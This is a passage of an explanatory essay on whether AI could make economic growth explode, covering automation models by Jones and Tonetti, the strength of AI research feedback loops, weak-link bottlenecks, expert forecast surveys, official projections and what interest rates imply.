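Korinek and Suh take the pace of automation as given, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) derives it from investment. Spending on computing power and algorithms makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model assumes that ideas get harder to find and that expanding quickly costs extra, which slows the build-up of chips and data centres. Users can change these assumptions in an online version, so GATE produces a range of scenarios rather than one forecast. Harford (2025) reports in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that Epoch AI has suggested growth could exceed 20 percent a year under certain conditions. Growth of 20 percent is still short of explosive, but it would double output in under four years.

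### The strength of the feedback so far

AI companies already use AI to improve AI, and economists have begun to ask whether that loop could sustain itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research fields that help one another, with higher output funding more research in all of them, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Growth explodes if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 percent of other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, and if there are bottlenecks, the result holds only if automation elsewhere advances fast enough.

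Before that paper appeared, the research group Forethought had estimated how likely each loop was to sustain accelerating AI progress by itself. It gave about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for making more chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. All these figures assume that AI research is fully automated.

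Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the loop is now. By their estimates, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort, including computing power for experiments, has also tripled each year. So it takes a tripling of effort to triple efficiency again. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about seven points. If those seven points made AI useful enough to triple research effort by themselves, progress could continue at the same pace without more people or chips. In general, progress accelerates if

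(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

The first term is about 1 and the third is about 6.5, so each point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research that much more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 thought that Claude made them about four times as productive. That comes to 9 percent a point over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Cunningham works, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers, which would imply 2 to 4 percent a point.

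They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models.

The margin is thinner than the comparison of 9 with 15 suggests. The 9 percent is an average over 16 points, so the later points could have added more. If the fourfold gain were real and the return had risen steadily from zero, the latest point would have added about 17 percent, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if growth in research effort were the same.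 The much smaller gains in METR's survey would still fall below that.

Several things could weaken the loop as it speeds up. One is that testing ideas in AI research takes computing power, much as some other research needs physical experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Better AI can propose more ideas, but if each one needs a large test, the supply of chips limits how fast researchers can test them. The first attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive. Higher revenue can buy more chips, and world computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but chips take longer to build than software takes to copy.

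AI may also be making the easy improvements first, in which case a burst of progress would end once they ran out. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples, which saves work without reaching the higher ones.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which AI research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, so steady progress would not show that the feedback loop is weak. Progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying. Companies that share improvements can cross the threshold for self-amplification together even if none of them would alone.

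Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think such an acceleration is more likely in the near term for work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than for the broad range of abilities that most jobs require. AI could then improve ever faster at writing better AI while growth in income per person stayed close to 2 percent.

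## How tasks that resist automation could hold growth down

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. Charles Jones said in a May 2026 talk that infinite software would make the country just 2 percent richer. Hospitals, building sites and schools would still need everything else they use. In his slides for that talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he calls such limits weak links, because the weakest part limits the whole. He cites the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after a single seal failed.

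### What free tasks are worth

Divide the economy's tasks into those that AI makes free, with output X, and the rest, with output R. Total output Y follows

Y^ρ = a × X^ρ + b × R^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a and b are fixed, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so X^ρ approaches zero as X grows without limit, leaving only b × R^ρ.

In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of spending. If the tasks in X took a share s before AI made them free, b × R^ρ was a share 1 − s of the old total. The new Y^ρ is therefore 1 − s times the old one, and

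new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of spending on the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ is one or more, making any task free would make output infinite. The gain is finite when σ is below one, but its size depends heavily on σ.

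Jones's 2 percent gain from software assumes a σ of 0.5. So does the rule on his slides that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP, and the rule is accurate only for small shares. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for a larger example, in which AI does half of all human work, worth a third of GDP, at no cost. It reports a gain of 18 percent, though the formula gives 19. The January version used 0.5 and got 50 percent. With a σ of 0.2, the gain would be 11 percent, and free software would add only 0.5 percent.

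The formula behind these figures holds R fixed, which means that the half of all workers who lose their tasks in this example stay idle. They would presumably do something else. If they moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour there, and worked as well as the people already doing them, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19, which is larger but still finite.

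A finite gain can also bring fast growth for a while. If AI made 95 percent of tasks free over ten years and σ were 0.5, output would grow about 35 percent a year for that decade. With a σ of 0.3, it would grow about 14 percent a year.

### Evidence on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. One review of many such studies finds an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures also include the effect of firms automating new tasks when labour is expensive, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on σ. But an upper limit of 0.7 allows a wide range of values, and the table shows how much the answer changes across that range.

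Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If σ is below one, this share should shrink as computing gets cheaper. With σ at 0.3 and computers confined to the same tasks, a tenfold fall in their price would have cut the share by about 80 percent. The share fell by only 30 percent, even though prices dropped enormously. Either computers took over many new tasks, which is how Jones and Tonetti think automation works, or σ is closer to one. We can't tell which from the income share alone.

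Software development gives more direct evidence of weak links. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. A release also requires someone to decide what to build, review the code and test it. At a σ of 0.3, the two figures are consistent if coding made up about half the cost of a release. Even free coding would then raise releases by only 35 percent, so most of the possible gain would already have occurred.

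That calculation is only a rough check. The 180 percent figure is the largest effect, not the average, and more coding activity may not produce more useful code. Developers may also put more into each release. The result describes how people work with AI now, so it is weak evidence of what will happen once AI can also review and test the code.

Jones also gives examples from outside software. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are more radiologists today and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so a machine that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable. Self-driving cars raced across a desert in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and their development has taken more than twenty years since. But where AI can do the whole job, as with Uber drivers, Jones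 expects pay to fall.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play a piece as it did two centuries earlier. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity is rising, or musicians will leave. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. This effect, called Baumol's cost disease, also occurs in teaching and nursing.

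The disease slows the whole economy because growth in productivity is an average, weighted by spending:

total growth = (share of A × growth of A) + (share of B × growth of B)

Suppose productivity grows 10 percent a year in task A and 0.5 percent in task B, and people start by spending equally on both. Total growth is then 5.3 percent. But A keeps getting cheaper relative to B, and with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, its share of spending falls to 22 percent after twenty years and 4 percent after fifty. Total growth falls to 2.6 percent and then to 0.9 percent, even though productivity in each task is still growing at its original rate.

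In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this idea to AI, arguing that whatever is essential and hard to improve may limit growth, however good an economy becomes at everything else. Their model still allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both production and research.

Automation works against the cost disease by moving tasks from the group where productivity grows slowly to the group where it grows quickly. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu showed in 2024 that the two forces can balance. Better machines shrink the share of income that goes to capital, newly automated tasks raise it, and growth can stay steady even though automation is far from complete. This balance is another possible explanation for the two percent trend. It also means that automation may have been important even though the trend was steady.

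### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure its importance. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines once they are cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so switching itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises later, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

They split TFP growth into two parts:

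TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is how fast people get better at their own tasks, plus all other sources of TFP growth. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at the tasks they do. For American private business in 1950–2023, the figures are

1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

with small differences from rounding.

The baseline comes from comparing two numbers. The first is a measure of labour's productivity, which grew 2.3 percent a year. Automation raises this measure even if nobody gets better at anything, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. The second number is the size of that effect:

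automation rate / (1 − σ) = 1.7 / 0.7 = 2.4 percent a year

The automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves −0.1, so people have hardly improved at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti think this is less strange than it sounds, because the official TFP figures already exclude gains from education, and a graduate without a computer probably writes essays or inverts matrices about as well today as in 1950.

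This method assumes that firms first automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking. If firms automated tasks that used much more labour than average, machines' true lead would be larger than 3.6 points.

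No statistical agency records how many tasks are automated, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that looks up sources and writes reports, to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed at least a hundred essential tasks that people could do and that already existed in 1950, and estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, machines did on average about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. People now do the other 19 percent but earn 58 percent of income, as one would expect if the scarcest tasks are paid the most.

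Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation mattered by imagining that it stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving as fast as they did, but only on the tasks they already performed. As those tasks get cheaper, their share of income falls almost to zero, and growth falls towards the baseline. In that case, TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. In computing, stopping automation in 1987 would have reduced later growth by only 20 percent, because baseline growth there was already fast.

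The 87 percent is meant as a lower limit, but it depends heavily on two uncertain inputs, σ and the automation rate. It falls to 57 percent with a σ of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with a σ of 0.5, exceeding 100 because the baseline is negative. The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate were half the Deep Research estimate, machines' lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline would account for nearly all TFP growth. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called using ChatGPT for this the "key 'weak link'" in the results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate its margin of error, but repetition would not reveal a mistake that the tool makes every time.

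### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to project future growth. In the model, output funds research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. They assume that ideas get harder to find, setting the exponent φ from the semi-endogenous equation at −2. They also assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, a number they chose by judgement.

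The first simulation continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. These two results don't quite fit together, because a 13 percent gain over forty years requires growth to average 0.3 points above trend. A steadily accelerating economy would therefore pass 2.5 percent by about 2060, which is still a slow acceleration.

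Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. If they can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth falls back towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti suggest that nursing a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten may need people for decades. In a middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Income follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years, so forecasters could not tell from decades of growth figures which one was coming.

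The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where they outpaced people by 9.5 points a year instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, but actual income per person grew 1.8 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. If the simulated path began today, income would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

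Jones and Tonetti trace the difference between the simulations to one number, Φ, which measures the strength of the feedback:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

If Φ is above one, growth eventually explodes even in the middle case. If it is below one, growth settles at

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

The computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent a year gives a Φ of about 2. For private business, a more exact calculation gives 0.95. At that value, with population growing 1 percent a year, income would eventually grow 19 percent a year, although reaching that rate would take a very long time.

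Φ is so close to one that small changes in σ determine whether growth explodes. The approximate formula and the private business figures give a Φ of 0.88 if σ is 0.2 and 1.3 if σ is 0.5. Φ reaches one when σ is about 0.32, and the available estimates are far too imprecise to show whether the economy is above or below that threshold.

### How the results have changed

The paper is a draft, and its numbers have moved a lot.

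| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' lead over people (points a year) | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| TFP growth lost by stopping automation in 1950 (percent) | 134 | 87 |
| Income above the old trend in 2060 (percent) | 19 | 13 |
| Feedback strength, Φ | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Long-run growth in the middle case | Explodes | 19 percent a year |

The change in σ explains the whole difference in the second and third rows, because the March version gives the same results as the January version when σ is 0.5. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes an online seminar with Jones and Tonetti, came out between the two versions and put automation's share of past growth at "around half".

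The January version had no computer-industry simulation. In his May slides, Jones calls this simulation "Moore's Law Everywhere" and shows faster growth than in the March version. The highest labelled growth rate is 13 percent, up from 9.6. A July post on the blog Bayesian Investor puts the 13 percent in 2040 and gives the paper's σ as 0.2. A lower σ should slow growth, so the newer simulation presumably assumes that machines improve faster. The slower simulation has hardly changed since March.

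Through these revisions, Jones has kept his broad conclusion that growth could explode, but slowly. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His essay, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that because of weak links, the dangers of AI may arrive before its benefits. Someone who misuses AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one link, while raising output requires improving nearly all of them.

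### The critics

Responding to the January version, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it can forecast the effects of AI. One of his objections is that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines together, whereas companies have a strong reason to direct research at the scarcest tasks because those tasks earn the most.

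Nursing and teaching have been getting more expensive for decades, so inventors have long had an incentive to automate them, and the historical automation rate already includes whatever they did in response. Coey's objection has force only if AI makes these tasks much easier to automate than they used to be.

He also suggests that AI may change how research works, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier discoveries, which would raise φ. The model is very sensitive to φ. Raising it from −2 to −1.8 would lift Φ in the private business simulation from 0.95 to about 1.02, enough for growth to explode eventually, though the effect over the next few decades would be much smaller. The January version included a test in which AI immediately makes research 25 percent more productive. Income after twenty years was then 22 percent above the old trend instead of 4 percent, or about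 one extra percentage point of growth a year.

Coey also proposes adding a separate stock of digital workers, which firms could expand by investing, and tasks that people and machines do together. In the model, a machine either replaces a person at a task or doesn't help at all. If AI made nurses and electricians faster without replacing them, the weak links would improve by more than the assumed 0.5 percent a year. This seems to be the easiest of his points to test, since it needs only data on how much AI helps people in occupations where productivity grows slowly.

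The March version came out eighteen days after his post. Its simulation of the computer industry partly addresses the complaint that the model only extrapolates the past, but this version still uses a single stock of ideas and a strict choice between person and machine.

Bayesian Investor mostly accepts the model but disputes the dates. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. As evidence, the blogger cites the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests, and early progress in robot dexterity. The blogger also notes that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

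The point about the data is fair, but the forecast depends on physical work following the same path as work on a computer, and METR's results don't show that it will. If robots did arrive that soon, Jones and Tonetti's model would also predict explosive growth, because no human weak links would be left.

Bayesian Investor blames the slow growth in the paper almost entirely on the low elasticity rather than on the slow pace of automation. The formula for Φ suggests that both matter. With σ at 0.3, raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 4 percent a year doubles Φ. Raising σ alone to about 0.7 would have the same effect. At an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year, the share of tasks that people do takes about 41 years to halve, which would slow the economy's transformation under any elasticity below one.

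The author also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do all human work, but expects energy and similar limits to become the new weak links. In that case the elasticity would still matter, because the formula applies to anything essential that lags behind. An economy with unlimited robot labour and scarce electricity would gain from the robots only as far as it could substitute them for power.

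## What economists and forecasters expect from AI

Most economists expect AI to improve greatly by 2030 and American growth to stay close to its trend. The fullest evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities ran between October 2025 and February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public.

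The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous names. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, which lowered the growth forecasts somewhat.

### Three scenarios for 2030

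Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do a task only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents knew that adoption might lag behind capability.

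On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Overall, they still expected total GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. If the population keeps growing about 0.6 percent a year, GDP per person would grow 1.9 percent a year, in line with the old trend. But government and private forecasters typically expect total GDP to grow only 1.7 percent a year in the long run, so the economists may think AI will mainly keep growth from slowing.

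The next table gives the median forecasts for 2045–2049 if progress is rapid. The per-person column again subtracts 0.6 points.

| Group | Growth of total GDP (percent a year) | Typical 80 percent range | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Superforecasters | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 | 3.4 |
| General public | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 | 3.9 |
| AI experts | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 | 4.7 |

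The paper's abstract summarises the experts' forecasts as "around 4%" and describes such changes as substantial but not unprecedented. Total GDP did grow 4.1 percent a year between 1951 and 1973, but the population was growing much faster then. Growth of 2.9 percent per person would be faster than in any period Jones lists since 1870, so even the economists' forecast for rapid progress breaks the two percent trend. No group's median forecast is close to 30 percent.

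If progress is rapid, economists also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They expect it to fall to 59.2 percent even if progress is slow, largely because the population is ageing. The 4.2-point difference between the two scenarios is about 11 million people, and the paper attributes roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI.

Some of the economists' answers are hard to reconcile. In the rapid scenario, GDP per person would about double by 2050, yet their median forecast is that a typical household's income would be only 24 percent above its 2023 level. They expect capital owners to receive more of the gains, with labour's share of output falling from 55 to 45 percent, but labour income per person would still rise by about 60 percent. Either they expect very unequal pay or they answered the two questions without checking that the answers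 were consistent.

In their written explanations, economists most often pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a rich economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

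The researchers suggest that respondents may have relied too much on past growth because the survey displayed it prominently. The 2018 survey of century-long growth had the same weakness.

### What the experts disagree about

Two economists can give different growth forecasts because they expect AI to develop differently or because they expect different effects from the same AI. To measure each source of disagreement, the researchers fitted a bell curve to each economist's answers, pooled the curves and split the variance by source. For growth in 2025–2029, 84 percent of the variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16 percent from different growth forecasts for the same scenario, and only 0.3 percent from different views of how likely the scenarios were. The researchers conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of capable AI rather than about whether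 it will arrive.

The result depends on these economists expecting AI to add little growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, increasing its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress raised growth from 2 to 30 percent, the same increase would add 3.7 points, and expected growth would depend heavily on the probability of rapid progress.

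The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts economists' disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. The paper acknowledges that its broad scenarios could blur the line between these two kinds of disagreement, but argues from the written answers that most respondents understood the scenarios in much the same way.

### Published estimates on one scale

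Published estimates differ from each other far more than the survey's groups do. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles fourteen of these estimates. Its "excess growth" column mixes GDP, labour productivity and TFP, and for the two highest estimates it gives total growth instead of the growth added by AI.

The lowest comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of each, and labour is a little over half of total cost, so

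gain in TFP = 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7 percent over ten years

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same kind of formula but interpret the evidence on each input differently and get 0.68 percent a year, almost ten times as much. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, the OECD, Goldman Sachs and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) also estimate the effects of AI over about a decade. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek add a lasting boost from faster innovation.

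The table shows these estimates as added growth. AI should not change the size of the population much, so it adds the same number of percentage points to total GDP growth as to growth per person. Where a source gives only TFP, the figure in the last column is 1.5 times the TFP figure, to allow for the investment that follows. Where a source gives output per hour, the figure is based on constant hours per person.

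| Estimate | Period | Added TFP growth (points a year) | Added growth of GDP, total or per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton | To 2035 | Not given separately | 0.15 |
| OECD, United States | Ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Ten years | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Survey economists, rapid scenario minus overall forecast | 2045–2049 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
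| Goldman Sachs | Ten years after wide adoption | Not given | 1.5 |
| BIS | Ten years | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Baily and colleagues | First ten years | Not given | 2.7 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 20 years | After automation | Not given | 16 |
| GATE, default settings | World, by 2035 | Not given | 27 |

The BIS figure is a productivity assumption that its economists put into a model, so it is not independent evidence. GATE's 30 percent growth is also not quite a forecast. Ege Erdil, its lead author, said he did not personally expect growth in the United States to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

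Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and largely agree about the economic effects of a given level of capability. The survey found the opposite. The table mostly supports Cunningham, since the estimates near the top are for AI that cuts costs in a limited share of tasks, while those in the last two rows are for AI that does nearly all tasks. But the survey's rapid scenario describes AI that surpasses people at most tasks, and economists still expect it to add only about one point to growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI that does nearly all human work is about as likely as not to make growth explosive. Part of that gap may arise because AI that surpasses people at "most" tasks could leave bottlenecks in place, but much of it must reflect disagreement about economics.

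### What official forecasters assume

CBO's growth forecast includes a boost from AI of 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI, an American think tank. That is about the size of Acemoglu's estimate and would leave output roughly 1 percent higher after ten years, compared with 6 or 7 percent at the middle of the OECD's range. CBO (2026) expects AI to support growth in 2027 and 2028, while lower immigration holds back the labour force.

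Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth by 2030, according to Resultsense (2025), a consultancy's website. The OBR forecasts that trend productivity growth will rise from 0.7 percent in 2026 to 1.0 percent in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*), so AI would account for most of the increase. The OBR also thinks AI could add up to 0.8 points over the next decade, mostly in the second half of that period (AllMind, *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*).

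In February 2026, Barr of the Federal Reserve described three possibilities: gradual adoption with productivity growth like that of the late 1990s, a "jobless boom", and a stall caused by shortages of data, electricity or capital. He judged that the evidence so far fit gradual adoption best, but he did not rule out the others. He cited an estimate that AI would add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, several times what CBO assumes.

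### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin (who also worked on the survey) and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that long-term interest rates also reflect what investors expect from AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer later, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. Either belief, if widespread, should raise long-term interest rates after inflation. They took the low rates of the time as a sign that investors expected neither outcome soon.

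The Ramsey rule from the carbon calculations shows the size of the effect. With the same values as before,

real interest rate = 0.2 + 1.25 × growth per person

Growth of 30 percent a year would imply a real interest rate of about 38 percent. CBO expects ten-year government bonds to yield 4.4 percent from 2031 and inflation to be 2.0 percent, according to CRFB (2026), a budget watchdog. That leaves a real rate of 2.4 percent, which corresponds to growth of about 1.8 percent per person. The 4.4 percent yield is a projection, but the market yield in February 2026 was nearly the same, at 4.2 percent, according to Axios' *Deficits to stay high, fiscal trajectory "not sustainable"* (2026).

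So investors clearly do not regard explosive growth within ten years as certain. They might still think it possible. Suppose there is a probability p that, before a bond pays out in T years, extra money will become almost worthless to its owner because everyone is either very rich or dead. The bond is then worth a fraction p less today, and its yearly yield rises by

−ln(1 − p) / T

A 10 percent chance of a transformation within ten years adds only 1.1 percentage points to the real interest rate. A real rate of about 2.4 percent is therefore consistent with either trend growth and no chance of a transformation, or ordinary growth of 0.9 percent and a 10 percent chance of one. For a thirty-year bond, a 10 percent chance adds less than 0.4 points and a 50 percent chance adds 2.3.

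Other forces can easily move interest rates by that much. CBO expects rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because it expects productivity to grow faster and partly because the government owes more. Some effects of AI could also push rates down. Workers who expect machines to take their jobs may save more, even while average income rises.

Markets may also be slow to correct a mistake. An investor who expects explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years before being proved right, and would gain nothing if AI caused human extinction.

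The Trump administration and Kevin Warsh, its nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, have used AI to argue for lower interest rates. Lawder and Cowan report that CBO's small estimate weakens that argument. A larger estimate might not have strengthened it, at least for long-term rates. Higher productivity can hold down inflation, but Barr notes that AI would also increase demand for capital. Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth also means higher real rates.

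### Signs that would come before faster growth

It will take a long time to tell from growth figures which of these expectations is right. Judging by post-war swings in growth, chance alone typically moves a five-year average by about 1.2 percentage points. Economists in the survey expect growth in 2025–2029 to be only 1.3 points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Their median forecasts of AI use in 2030 differ much more clearly between the two scenarios.

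| Measure | Recent figure | Slow scenario, 2030 | Rapid scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, five-year average (percent a year) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Labour's share of output (percent) | 55.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI (percent) | 3.4 | 8.0 | 24.2 |
| AI's share of US electricity use (percent) | 1 | 2.3 | 7.4 |

The last two measures could show within a few years whether AI is advancing and spreading quickly. However, heavy use of AI with growth near 2 percent could mean that its effect on growth is either delayed or permanently limited, and these measures cannot distinguish between the two.

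The share of jobs that AI completes from start to finish is more informative than surveys of how many firms or workers use AI, which don't show how much of the work still needs a person. If weak links limit output, even free AI brings only a limited gain while an essential part of the work still needs a person. If the human part of most jobs, including nursing and building work, keeps shrinking towards nothing, growth becomes much more likely to accelerate. If it stalls at a tenth or a twentieth, bottlenecks will probably persist.

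Labour's share of output is also useful evidence, because workers can keep a large share only while some essential tasks still need them. A steep fall in the share, together with falling wages, would therefore point towards explosive growth. A stable share would be weaker evidence for bottlenecks, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model can keep rising until automation is nearly complete. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher profits in industries with little competition.

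Explosive growth would also need an investment boom first. In GATE, spending on computing rises about 50-fold and may exceed 10 percent of world output. Epoch AI estimates that five of the largest technology companies invested about $450 billion in 2025, roughly 1.5 percent of American GDP, though not all of it went to AI or was spent in the United States. High spending could also be a mistake, and Barr recalls the railway and fibre-optic booms that ended in financial stress. The return on the spending is therefore a better sign of whether growth will accelerate. If each extra dollar of computing keeps earning as much as the last while total spending multiplies, machines are replacing the scarce inputs, but if returns fall quickly, something else is holding output back.

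Anyone who expects a delayed acceleration should also say how long the delay could last. Goldman Sachs's economists observe that past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, that would be the early 2040s. In the Census Bureau survey that Barr cites, 17 percent of American businesses used AI in December 2025. Growth of 2 percent in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence against a delayed acceleration, but the evidence would be much stronger if growth were still 2 percent after most firms had adopted AI and machines were doing most jobs from start to finish.
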